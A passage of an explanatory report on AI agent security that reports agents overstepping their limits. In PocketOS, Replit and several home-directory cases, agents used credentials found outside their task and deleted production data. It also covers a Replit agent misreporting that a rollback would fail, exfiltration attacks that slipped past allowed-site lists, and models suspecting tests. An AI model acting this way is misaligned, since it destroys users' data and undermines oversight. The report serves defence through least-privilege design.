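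Some leaks occur without the agent choosing to send data anywhere. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the user can choose "don't ask again", and the software saves the approved command in a settings file. If the command contains a password, the file does too, and some developers published these files with their code. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 in local settings files and another 1,160 in places such as older versions of the code and saved chats. That totals 2,282, so the two reports may be counting different things. Better judgement by the model would not change how the software stores the passwords.

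GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reported that code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at about twice the rate of human developers' changes in 2025. *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), a summary on the OECD's AI incident monitor, also cites nearly 29 million exposed secrets. The assistants may not have caused the difference in rates, because developers who use them may be less experienced or may work on different kinds of projects.

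### Fixing one channel at a time

Willison writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks on his list, usually by closing the channel that the data left through. EchoLeak took about four months from report to fix, and Reprompt about five. Closing a channel protects data even if the model still follows planted instructions, but the fix has to cover every channel the agent can send data through.

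EchoLeak and SearchLeak show how hard that is. Both, a year apart, got an image request past a list of approved sites by using a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address. AgentFlayer needed no relay because the approved storage service gave its customers a record of the requests. In all three cases, the safeguard approved the site that received the request but did not control who could obtain the data from that site. These cases illustrate the limit that *DelegateGuard* proved for permitted destinations that outsiders can observe.

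The published reports show that similar weaknesses remained elsewhere in Microsoft's products after it had repaired one, but they don't show that SearchLeak defeated the repair for EchoLeak. EchoLeak and SearchLeak were a year apart, and Reprompt affected the separate consumer product, although The Next Web describes three Copilot disclosures in six months, "each bypassing protections the previous fix was supposed to establish".

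These cases also can't show whether attacks are becoming easier or harder. Researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom count those that fail, so disclosures could keep appearing even if models had become much better at resisting planted text. Success rates in controlled tests are better evidence of the trend.

The lack of known victims is also hard to interpret. Microsoft told Aim Labs that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Microsoft could search its own server logs for signs of an attack, but its customers had much less evidence to examine, because in EchoLeak and SearchLeak the browser sent its request to a trusted Microsoft service, which then connected to the attacker's server.

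Microsoft could fix Copilot for all users by changing its own servers. Willison warns that vendors cannot do this for people who combine tools themselves, because the private data, the untrusted content and the channel for sending data out may each come from a different supplier. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content separate from internal documents, and report that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Excluding these messages limits Copilot's exposure to untrusted content and doesn't depend on finding every channel through which data could leave, but Copilot then can't use them even when they contain the answer to the user's question.

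## How agents delete data that nobody asked them to delete

In several well-known deletions in 2025 and 2026, a user gave an agent an ordinary task and the agent deleted data it had no reason to touch. No outsider had planted text for the agent to find. One widely reported case happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses.

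### The PocketOS deletion

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the events of the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway and was using Cursor, a coding tool whose agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for a credential for the deletion and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it also permitted deletions.

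The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway because he believes both companies advertised protections that did not work. But he also accepts some responsibility. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes a reply in which he says PocketOS's mistake was to have a production key on its computer.

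### Two accounts of the lost data

Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He believed the backups were gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Staff filled in the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

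In Railway's blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume immediately, but gives a different account of the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the request also triggered deletion of the backups linked to the volume, which made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the database with all of the customer's data. The two accounts also differ on whether Railway offered narrower tokens, which the next section covers.

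Reports that PocketOS lost data permanently are therefore out of date. Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*), and PC Gamer also reports that the company is back to normal. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) still wrote in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that some recent data was gone for good. There is a small doubt about whether everything was recovered, because PC Gamer mentions only "a more recent backup", which may not include all data up to the moment of deletion.

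The timing is less clear than the sequence of events. Live Science dates the deletion to 24 April, which matches Crane's mention of a Railway announcement on 23 April, "the day before our incident". Crane's post also says the deletion happened "yesterday", which gives the wrong date if counted back from a later copy. None of these accounts dates the recovery. PC Gamer says it took multiple days, and Halamish and Tokarev say more than two, but Abdelwahab reported that the database had been restored when Crane's post had been circulating for about a day.

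### Instructions with no enforcement

The agent at PocketOS had instructions against this kind of action. Cursor's standing instructions told it not to run destructive commands in Git, a system that records versions of files, unless the user asked for them. PocketOS had added its own safety rules. The Git rule did not literally cover a request to a storage provider, though a person would have understood the intention. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", and the lack of any software between the agent and Railway to enforce them mattered more than their wording.

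The same weakness appeared a year earlier on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an agent builds it. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the platform. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system.

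Software companies often enforce a freeze with a technical lock that rejects changes. Lemkin's freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction, because the agent could still write to the production database during the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes to the system. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, and it started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. With separate databases, an agent working on development code has no connection to the production data, so it can't delete that data even if it ignores the user's instructions.

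Such modes protect data only if the software enforces them correctly. Cursor already had a planning mode that it advertised as read-only until the user approved the plan. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told Cursor's agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits.

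An instruction can make a destructive call much less likely, but it can't make one impossible. Suppose an instruction cuts the chance of a wrong deletion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 each time an agent has the opportunity to make one. If a company's agents have a million such opportunities a year, the instruction prevents about 990 wrong deletions, but about ten still happen.

### Wrong beliefs about the target

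In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The project was software for analysing historical data on stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes the agent's task as copying the necessary files, correcting and testing the copy, and leaving the originals alone.

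The developer had divided the work into 11 tasks, and the first ten went well. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called a mirror. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old one. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The agent's script left the links themselves intact but followed them and deleted the files they led to.

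The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted, and the developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project. The script deleted about 540 files a second on average, so someone who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost thousands. It also damaged the project's local Git history. According to InternetUA, Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents. The developer had no current copy in a remote repository.

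The ten successful tasks gave the developer little assurance. An agent that fails on a quarter of its tasks has about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row, and the earlier tasks may never have required it to delete a folder full of links.

The developer is the only source for this account. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the original post is no longer on Reddit. InternetUA suggests that it came down because it included a photograph of a screen. The developer's explanation is plausible, though, since human programmers also mistakenly write deletion scripts that follow links. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov says the built-in version does not run on Windows unless the user has installed WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

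OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar problem in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, on "a handful of reports" that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This most commonly happened when users gave Codex full access to the computer and ran it without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to change the setting that programs use to find the user's home directory, so that it would point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory, which usually holds the user's personal files.

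The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in a Mac home directory this way during a clean-up task, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* describes a report by the software developer Bruno Lemos that the same model had deleted an entire production database. A mistake about the home directory doesn't obviously explain that loss, unless the database was stored there. Sottiaux described only the most common pattern, so GPT-5.6 may have deleted data in other ways too. In August, OpenAI changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion before carrying it out, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

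Anthropic's models have made the same kind of mistake. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that deleted a home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware) describes a deletion during a test of safeguards against such losses, and suggests that an automatic switch to the older model Opus 4.8 may have contributed. A similar switch occurred in Anthropic's coding test of Fable 5.1.

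In these cases, the agent acted as if a name or link pointed to one thing when it pointed to another. A folder in the mirror was part of the live project, and a path that should have been temporary was the user's home directory. A path or identifier often doesn't show whether it refers to a disposable copy or the only original. The agent can find out by inspecting the target first, but this takes extra calls.

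### Obstacles that agents remove

A wrong belief about the target can explain why an agent deleted the wrong data, but not why it deleted anything. At PocketOS, the task did not call for a deletion, but the agent tried to get past the credential mismatch by deleting something. Halamish and Tokarev mention a similar decision at Amazon, where an agent chose to delete and recreate part of a production environment during troubleshooting. A later section covers the outage that followed.

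People often fix software by deleting something and rebuilding it, because this often clears a fault that nobody has diagnosed. Deletion does little harm when a program can regenerate what was lost, such as a temporary file or a test copy, but an agent that has learned this method may also use it on an irreplaceable database.

Agents may also delete a user's changes that get in their way. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. For example, an agent rewriting a file might find that the user has changed it. Restoring its own version would let the agent continue as planned, but would also delete the user's work. Checking the file path would not prevent this, because the agent is changing the intended file.

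| Case | What the agent was doing | Why it deleted something | Why it hit the wrong data | Protection that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | To get past a credential mismatch | The volume held production data | A token without delete permission, or a confirmation step |
| Replit, July 2025 | Building software during a freeze | Unclear | The agent could reach the live database | A technical lock behind the freeze |
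| Live project on Windows, September 2026 | Rebuilding a test copy | To replace a copy it could not update in place | Links in the copy led to the originals | A sandbox limited to the copy |
| Shumer's home directory, July 2026 | Cleaning up files | The clean-up required some deletion | The agent used the wrong path | A check of the target before deletion |

### The agent's written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data at PocketOS. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and PC Gamer concludes that the AI knew it was breaking its own guidelines and went ahead anyway.

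The reply is weak evidence for either claim. The model wrote it after the event, generating a likely continuation of the preceding text, as it always does. That text included the safety rules, the record of its calls and a question from a user whose database was gone. An apology that goes through the rules one by one is a likely response to that material, whatever led the model to make the call. Live Science makes a similar point and adds that earlier studies found that agents can tell users what they want to hear.

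Some parts of such a statement are easy to check against a log of tool calls, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the deletion. But the log can't confirm that the agent "guessed" the volume belonged to staging, because it would look the same if the agent had never considered the question.

The Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data and told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future. The agent also said that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. A person might give that explanation, but nothing in the published account supports it.

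An agent's report of what happened is more useful than its explanation of why. After the script finished in the September case, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. The developer could check that against the log and the disk. A quick warning can also limit the damage, because recovery software may still be able to restore deleted files until new ones overwrite them.

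A developer could test what caused a deletion by restarting the agent many times from just before the deletion and changing one thing at a time. If the agent still deleted the volume when its credentials worked, the credential mismatch was not the cause. If adding "production" to the volume's name stopped the deletion, the cause was probably the agent's mistaken belief about what it was deleting. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports such an experiment.

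Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it acts. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The analysis indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is better evidence than a later apology, although it concerns a different model from the one at PocketOS and the methods are still imprecise. It also suggests that some destructive actions are not simple mistakes, and that repeating a rule may not improve the behaviour of a model that already represents the action as forbidden.

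### What incident counts can show

To try to count such cases, Halamish and Tokarev of the data security company Cyera collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, safety research, the security press and discussion threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, identify damage caused by agents and sort it into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

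The three main categories add up to 218 cases, which doesn't match either total, and Cyera doesn't explain the difference. They contain 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. The largest group within real-world damage is deletion of data or code, with 65 cases. Some of the other cases, such as robotaxis stopping in traffic, have little to do with agents making tool calls.

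The 188 cases do not give a rate, because a rate also needs the number of tasks that agents carried out. The number of published cases can be written as

N = T × p × r

where T is the number of tasks, p is the probability that a task causes harm, and r is the share of harmful cases that somebody reports publicly. Cyera measured only N. If every deletion became public, 65 deletions in ten million tasks would be about one in 154,000, and 65 in ten billion would be one in 154 million. Halamish and Tokarev themselves believe that companies keep many incidents quiet, especially exposed secrets and access problems.

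For the same reason, the growth in cases doesn't show that agents became more dangerous. Cyera found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. It links the increase to the spread of coding agents, which would increase T. Press coverage of early cases may also have led more people to report theirs, which would increase r. The probability of harm per task could have fallen over the same months.

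The deletions in Cyera's collection involved several agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Replit, Gemini CLI and Devin. In one case, a user reported losing large parts of a Windows drive after leaving Claude Code unattended for about 40 minutes. However, many of the cases each rest on a single user's report, and Cyera's description of PocketOS contains at least one error that its review did not catch.

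The companies that run agents can calculate rates more easily, because they can count tasks. OpenAI has said only that the Codex deletions happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Anthropic has published some figures for related behaviour. Its automated monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%, according to hugobowne's notes on its April 2026 system card in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. One task can involve hundreds of outputs, so the rate per task would be higher. Neither figure covers deletions, and both leave out anything the monitoring missed.

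### Tests of destructive behaviour

Developers also test models in situations where a destructive action is tempting or easy to take by mistake. OpenAI built one such test for GPT-5.3-Codex after its earlier models had reacted badly to users' edits. During training, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and OpenAI rewarded the model if it did not undo them. OwnYourAI reproduces the scores from OpenAI's system card, where a higher score is better: GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, the next three versions 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88.

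If the score is the share of cases in which the model avoided a destructive action, failures fell from 34% to 12%. OpenAI introduced the test to measure whether this training had worked, so the improvement may be smaller in situations unlike those in the training. For example, a model that has learned to preserve a user's edits may still delete a storage volume.

The notes by hugobowne also include a test of Opus 4.6, the model that PocketOS was using. In simulated Claude Code sessions, it behaved destructively in 40% to 48% of cases, compared with 18% to 25% for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures come from prefill conditions, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's output and the model continues from there. This can put the model in situations it would seldom reach by itself, so the figures are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often Opus 4.6 deleted data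 in ordinary work.

Later models have mostly improved, but not with every release. Anthropic reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions from Opus 4.8 than from Opus 4.7. Before the Codex deletions, however, OpenAI's simulations had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, a category that includes deleting data. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also found that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office settings.

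Anthropic's test results from November 2026 are relevant to an earlier step in the PocketOS sequence, the use of a credential that was not part of the task. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in tests in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the result is also relevant to Fable 5.2.

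The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, since a model may be more careful when it suspects a test. The percentages also apply only to scenarios in which a credential or file was within reach. How often such situations arise in a real company depends on how many usable keys people leave where an agent can find them, as PocketOS did.

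## Limiting what an agent's credentials can reach

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. It doesn't rely on the model's judgement, unlike the instructions that failed at PocketOS and Replit. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons.

### Counting what a token permits

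Suppose a company keeps 4,000 files with a cloud provider, in four projects that each contain five folders of 200 files. The provider's API offers four operations on a file: read, overwrite, delete and share. The company wants an agent to summarise the 200 files in one folder. In the table, each combination of a file and an operation counts as one possible action.

| Token | Files | Operations on each | Possible actions | Actions that destroy data |
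|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account | 4,000 | 4 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| One project | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| One folder, read-only | 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 |

The task needs 200 actions, and the account-wide token permits 80 times as many. With the project token, the agent can't reach the other three projects, but it could still delete the files it was supposed to summarise. With the folder token, it can't delete anything, but it can read all 200 files and might leak them through another tool.

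If A is the set of actions open to the agent and h(a) is the harm that action a could do, then the total harm H has an upper limit:

H ≤ Σ h(a), summed over every action a in A

This assumes that the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. The limit doesn't depend on how likely the model is to make a mistake, so it holds even if an attacker fully controls the model.

However, A includes the actions permitted by every credential the agent can find, not only the token it received for the task. At PocketOS, the agent used a token from an unrelated file. If one of the 200 files in the example contains a database password, the agent may be able to reach that database too.

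*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. This is especially hard to achieve with general-purpose agents, which do many kinds of tasks and choose their tools as they go. Surapani and colleagues add that this flexibility tempts developers to give an agent a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

### Leaving the choice to the agent

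A company could instead grant broad access and rely on the agent to use as little of it as possible. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. The first call to an ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

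Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool without first trying every ordinary one in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but turned to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Similarly, the PocketOS agent looked for another credential after running into a mismatch.

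In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its level of privilege. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, they mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones once. Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools. In the best case, the two together raised the share of scenarios that a model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the remaining scenarios, the model used a powerful tool or failed to finish.

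Both studies used models older than today's leading ones, which may make better choices. Parkinson and colleagues still regard labels as a low-effort addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it, because the agent can ignore them.

### Railway's four levels of access

Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access to Railway, the cloud provider that PocketOS used. An account token covers everything in the user's account. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it, such as staging. The fourth uses OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program limited access to their account on another service without sharing their password.

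The token at PocketOS had account-wide access. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed, but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which scope to pick, and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. Crane, however, complained that Railway offered no suitably narrow token.

Both could be partly right. The first three kinds of token differ in which resources they cover, and Abdelwahab mentions no limit on the operations they permit. PocketOS needed a token to add and remove web domains. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the production database, but a token for managing production domains might still have let the agent delete it.

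Railway also runs an MCP server for agents. The user signs in through a browser and selects workspaces and projects, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent could still misuse one of those tools in a project the user had selected, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The server also doesn't protect a company that leaves an account-wide token on the same computer as the agent, because the agent can use that token to call Railway's API directly.

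### OAuth consent and Google Drive's scopes

During an OAuth sign-in, the service shows the user the scopes the program has requested. Google writes each scope as a text string that identifies the product, the kind of data and the level of access. According to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, a user can approve a program's request for Calendar and refuse its request for Gmail.

The user can choose only among the scopes that the program requests, and the program can request only those that the service has defined. These are the main choices for files in Google's *DriveScopes*:

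| Scope | Files covered | Permitted operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full drive | All of the user's files | See, edit, create and delete |
| Per-file | Only the files used with this program | See, edit, create and delete |
| Read-only | All of the user's files | See and download |

The per-file scope protects most of the user's drive, but it allows deletion as well as editing. An agent that corrects spelling mistakes in a report therefore needs a scope that also lets it delete the report. The list has no general scope that allows editing without deletion, or read-only access to just the files the user selects. Google Cloud has an even broader scope, which Google describes as permission to "see, edit, configure, and delete" the user's cloud data.

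A connector can compensate by offering the agent an editing tool but no delete tool. This works as long as the agent can't get the token itself. Software can also check the details of each call, as the next section explains.

Google expects developers to explain why they need each scope, according to its *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, but some programs still request full access. In a forum post, *Support Google Drive Integration Using Restricted drive.file OAuth Scope*, a customer asks the project management company Asana to switch its Google Drive integration from the full-drive scope to the per-file one. The customer's organisation blocks any program that requests full access, so its staff can't use the integration.

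### Cloud roles and deny rules

Cloud platforms usually grant permissions through roles, which are named sets of permissions that an administrator assigns to a person, a group or a program. On Google Cloud, administrators can assign roles for a whole organisation, a folder, a project or a single resource. Lower levels inherit roles assigned at higher levels, so a role assigned for convenience years ago may give an agent access to a database created yesterday.

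A deny rule overrides such grants. It lists permissions that certain people or programs may not use, and Google Cloud's *Deny policies* explains that the platform checks these rules before any role. In one example, a company labels its projects "dev", "test" or "prod", and a rule prevents everyone outside an administrators' group from deleting projects labelled "prod". Bola and Kiran both have a role that permits deletion, but only Kiran is in the group, so Bola can delete development and test projects but not production ones.

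The rule depends on accurate labels, so it does not protect a production project that nobody has labelled. Another of Google Cloud's examples is safer because it blocks deletion of every project except those labelled "test". Under that rule, forgetting to label a test project only blocks its deletion. Deny rules also cover only some permissions, and an administrator can attach them to an organisation, folder or project but not to a single resource.

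### Separate identities for agents

A deny rule for an agent works only if the service can distinguish the agent from its user. If Kiran's agent signs in as Kiran, it can delete any production project Kiran can delete. If the agent has its own identity, the company can give it narrower permissions than Kiran's and withdraw them without locking Kiran out. The service's logs will also show which of the two made a call.

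Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrow roles may read or change sensitive data beyond its intended permissions. It adds that a mistake in those permissions may do more damage than it would with a traditional automated account, because an agent can work across several systems in one task. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension of the Model Context Protocol that would give people, agents and tools separate digital identities. Every operation would carry details of who requested it and on whose behalf.

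Agents also pass work to other agents, and a limit can be lost in the handoff, as in the invoice example in the first section. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys credentials that prevent this cryptographically. An agent can add restrictions to such a credential before passing it on, but it cannot remove existing ones.

### Short-lived tokens and step-up requests

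A token that expires after a few minutes is of little use to someone who steals it the next day, but expiry does much less to prevent mistakes during a task. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a five-minute token would have lasted long enough to allow it.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when it needs them, a process called step-up authorisation. If a call requires a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses it and names the missing scope. The agent's software can then request a new token, which may require the user's consent.

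The software should request the missing scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so that the agent keeps the access it still needs. Permissions therefore accumulate during a long task. An agent that edits one file and then reads a hundred others may keep its write access the whole time. The software can also ask for a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks can run for long periods and need more permissions along the way. Refresh tokens make such tasks practical but weaken the protection that short-lived tokens provide against theft.

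### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An intermediary is a program that holds the real credentials and passes the agent's calls to the service. It checks each call and attaches the credential before forwarding it. If the agent searches the computer for tokens, it will find none that the service would accept, unless someone has left another valid one there.

Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called SUDP, in which the user approves a description of one operation and the intermediary carries out only that operation. This gives the agent very little room for mistakes, but the user has to approve many operations if the task has many steps.

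### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) combines an intermediary with automatic selection of permissions. The agent first submits a plan of its tool calls. MiniScope determines which scopes the plan needs and asks the user to approve any that are new. The user can allow them always, for the current session or once, or can refuse. The agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope, which checks each later call against the approved scopes and forwards it with the user's real credentials.

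Choosing the scopes is harder than it may seem, because several scopes can permit the same call. In Google Calendar, this applies to 24 of 37 API methods, which are the individual operations that the API offers. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem:

minimise Σ cost(s) · x_s

Here x_s is 1 if the selection includes scope s and 0 if it doesn't. Every call in the plan must be permitted by at least one selected scope. Each scope is weighted by the number of methods it permits.

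For example, suppose a plan has two calls. Scope P permits four methods, including both calls. Scope Q permits three methods, including the first call, and scope R permits three, including the second. Picking the narrowest scope for each call gives Q and R, whose method counts add up to six, while the solver picks P, which permits four.

MiniScope can also stop an agent from following some planted instructions. In one example, the user asks the agent to reply to an email and approves read-only access to Gmail. The email contains a planted request to delete the message, so the agent's new plan needs permission to delete. MiniScope prompts the user for that permission, and the user refuses. But the refusal stops the whole task, so the agent doesn't send the reply either.

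Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests written by a language model for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time an agent took. When they asked language models to select the scopes instead, proprietary models from 2025 matched MiniScope's choice in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the simulated user had to confirm permissions for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. No real people took part, so the study can't show how often users would approve a request without reading it.

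The team also compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the minimum for the tools they offered. It found six connectors with more than they needed:

| Connector | Methods permitted | Methods under the minimum scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
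| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested permission to change and delete emails and events, although ChatGPT presented them as read-only.

MiniScope's cost formula counts a method that deletes a file the same as one that lists files, so the lowest-cost selection isn't always the safest. It also ignores how much data a scope covers. For example, it treats read access to a user's own calendar events and to public events as equivalent, because both scopes permit the same methods. Developers can substitute another formula, but they would have to decide how much worse a deletion is than a read.

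*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether only one selection minimises the formula. If one selection lets the agent share files and another with the same value lets it delete them, the formula doesn't favour either. MiniScope also can't stop an agent from misusing a scope the user has already approved.

### Connectors that change after approval

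A connector may gain new capabilities after a company has reviewed and approved it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors already available in Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931 of them, or 37%.

Antipov reported the study in July under a headline that said a third of connectors had changed their permissions, but the 37% figure covers changes of any kind. Many of these changes had nothing to do with permissions. For example, PromptArmor counted 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions and 664 tools that accepted different inputs.

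Connectors requested 86 new OAuth scopes during the study. Even if each came from a different connector, only 3.4% of the sample would have requested more permissions. The real share is probably lower, because some connectors added many scopes at once. Slack's connector went from one scope to 34, and Brex, a finance service, added 16.

The number of new scopes doesn't fully measure the risk. If a connector already has a token that permits deletion, its developer can add a delete tool without requesting a new scope, and the user may never see another consent screen. Connectors in the study gained 1,686 tools, and 21 connectors that had been read-only gained tools that could create, edit or delete content. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools, none of them marked as destructive, to 24, four of which were.

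PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors such changes, says they rarely come with a notification or a new request for consent. The "every nine minutes" in its title is hard to reproduce from its figures. The changes it lists total about 3,900 over six weeks, or roughly one every 15 minutes, so it may have counted other kinds as well.

A narrow token limits what new tools can do, and companies can also restrict the tools themselves. PromptArmor's *The risks of connectors in your AI applications* describes Claude settings that control permissions for individual tools. ETDI, another approach in Zhou and Zhang's survey, has the provider sign each version of a tool's definition and the permissions the tool requires. Software could then detect a changed definition and ask for approval again.

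### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen connector tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites. Customers had connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. The attackers extracted the data with their own software and did not trick or involve the chat agent.

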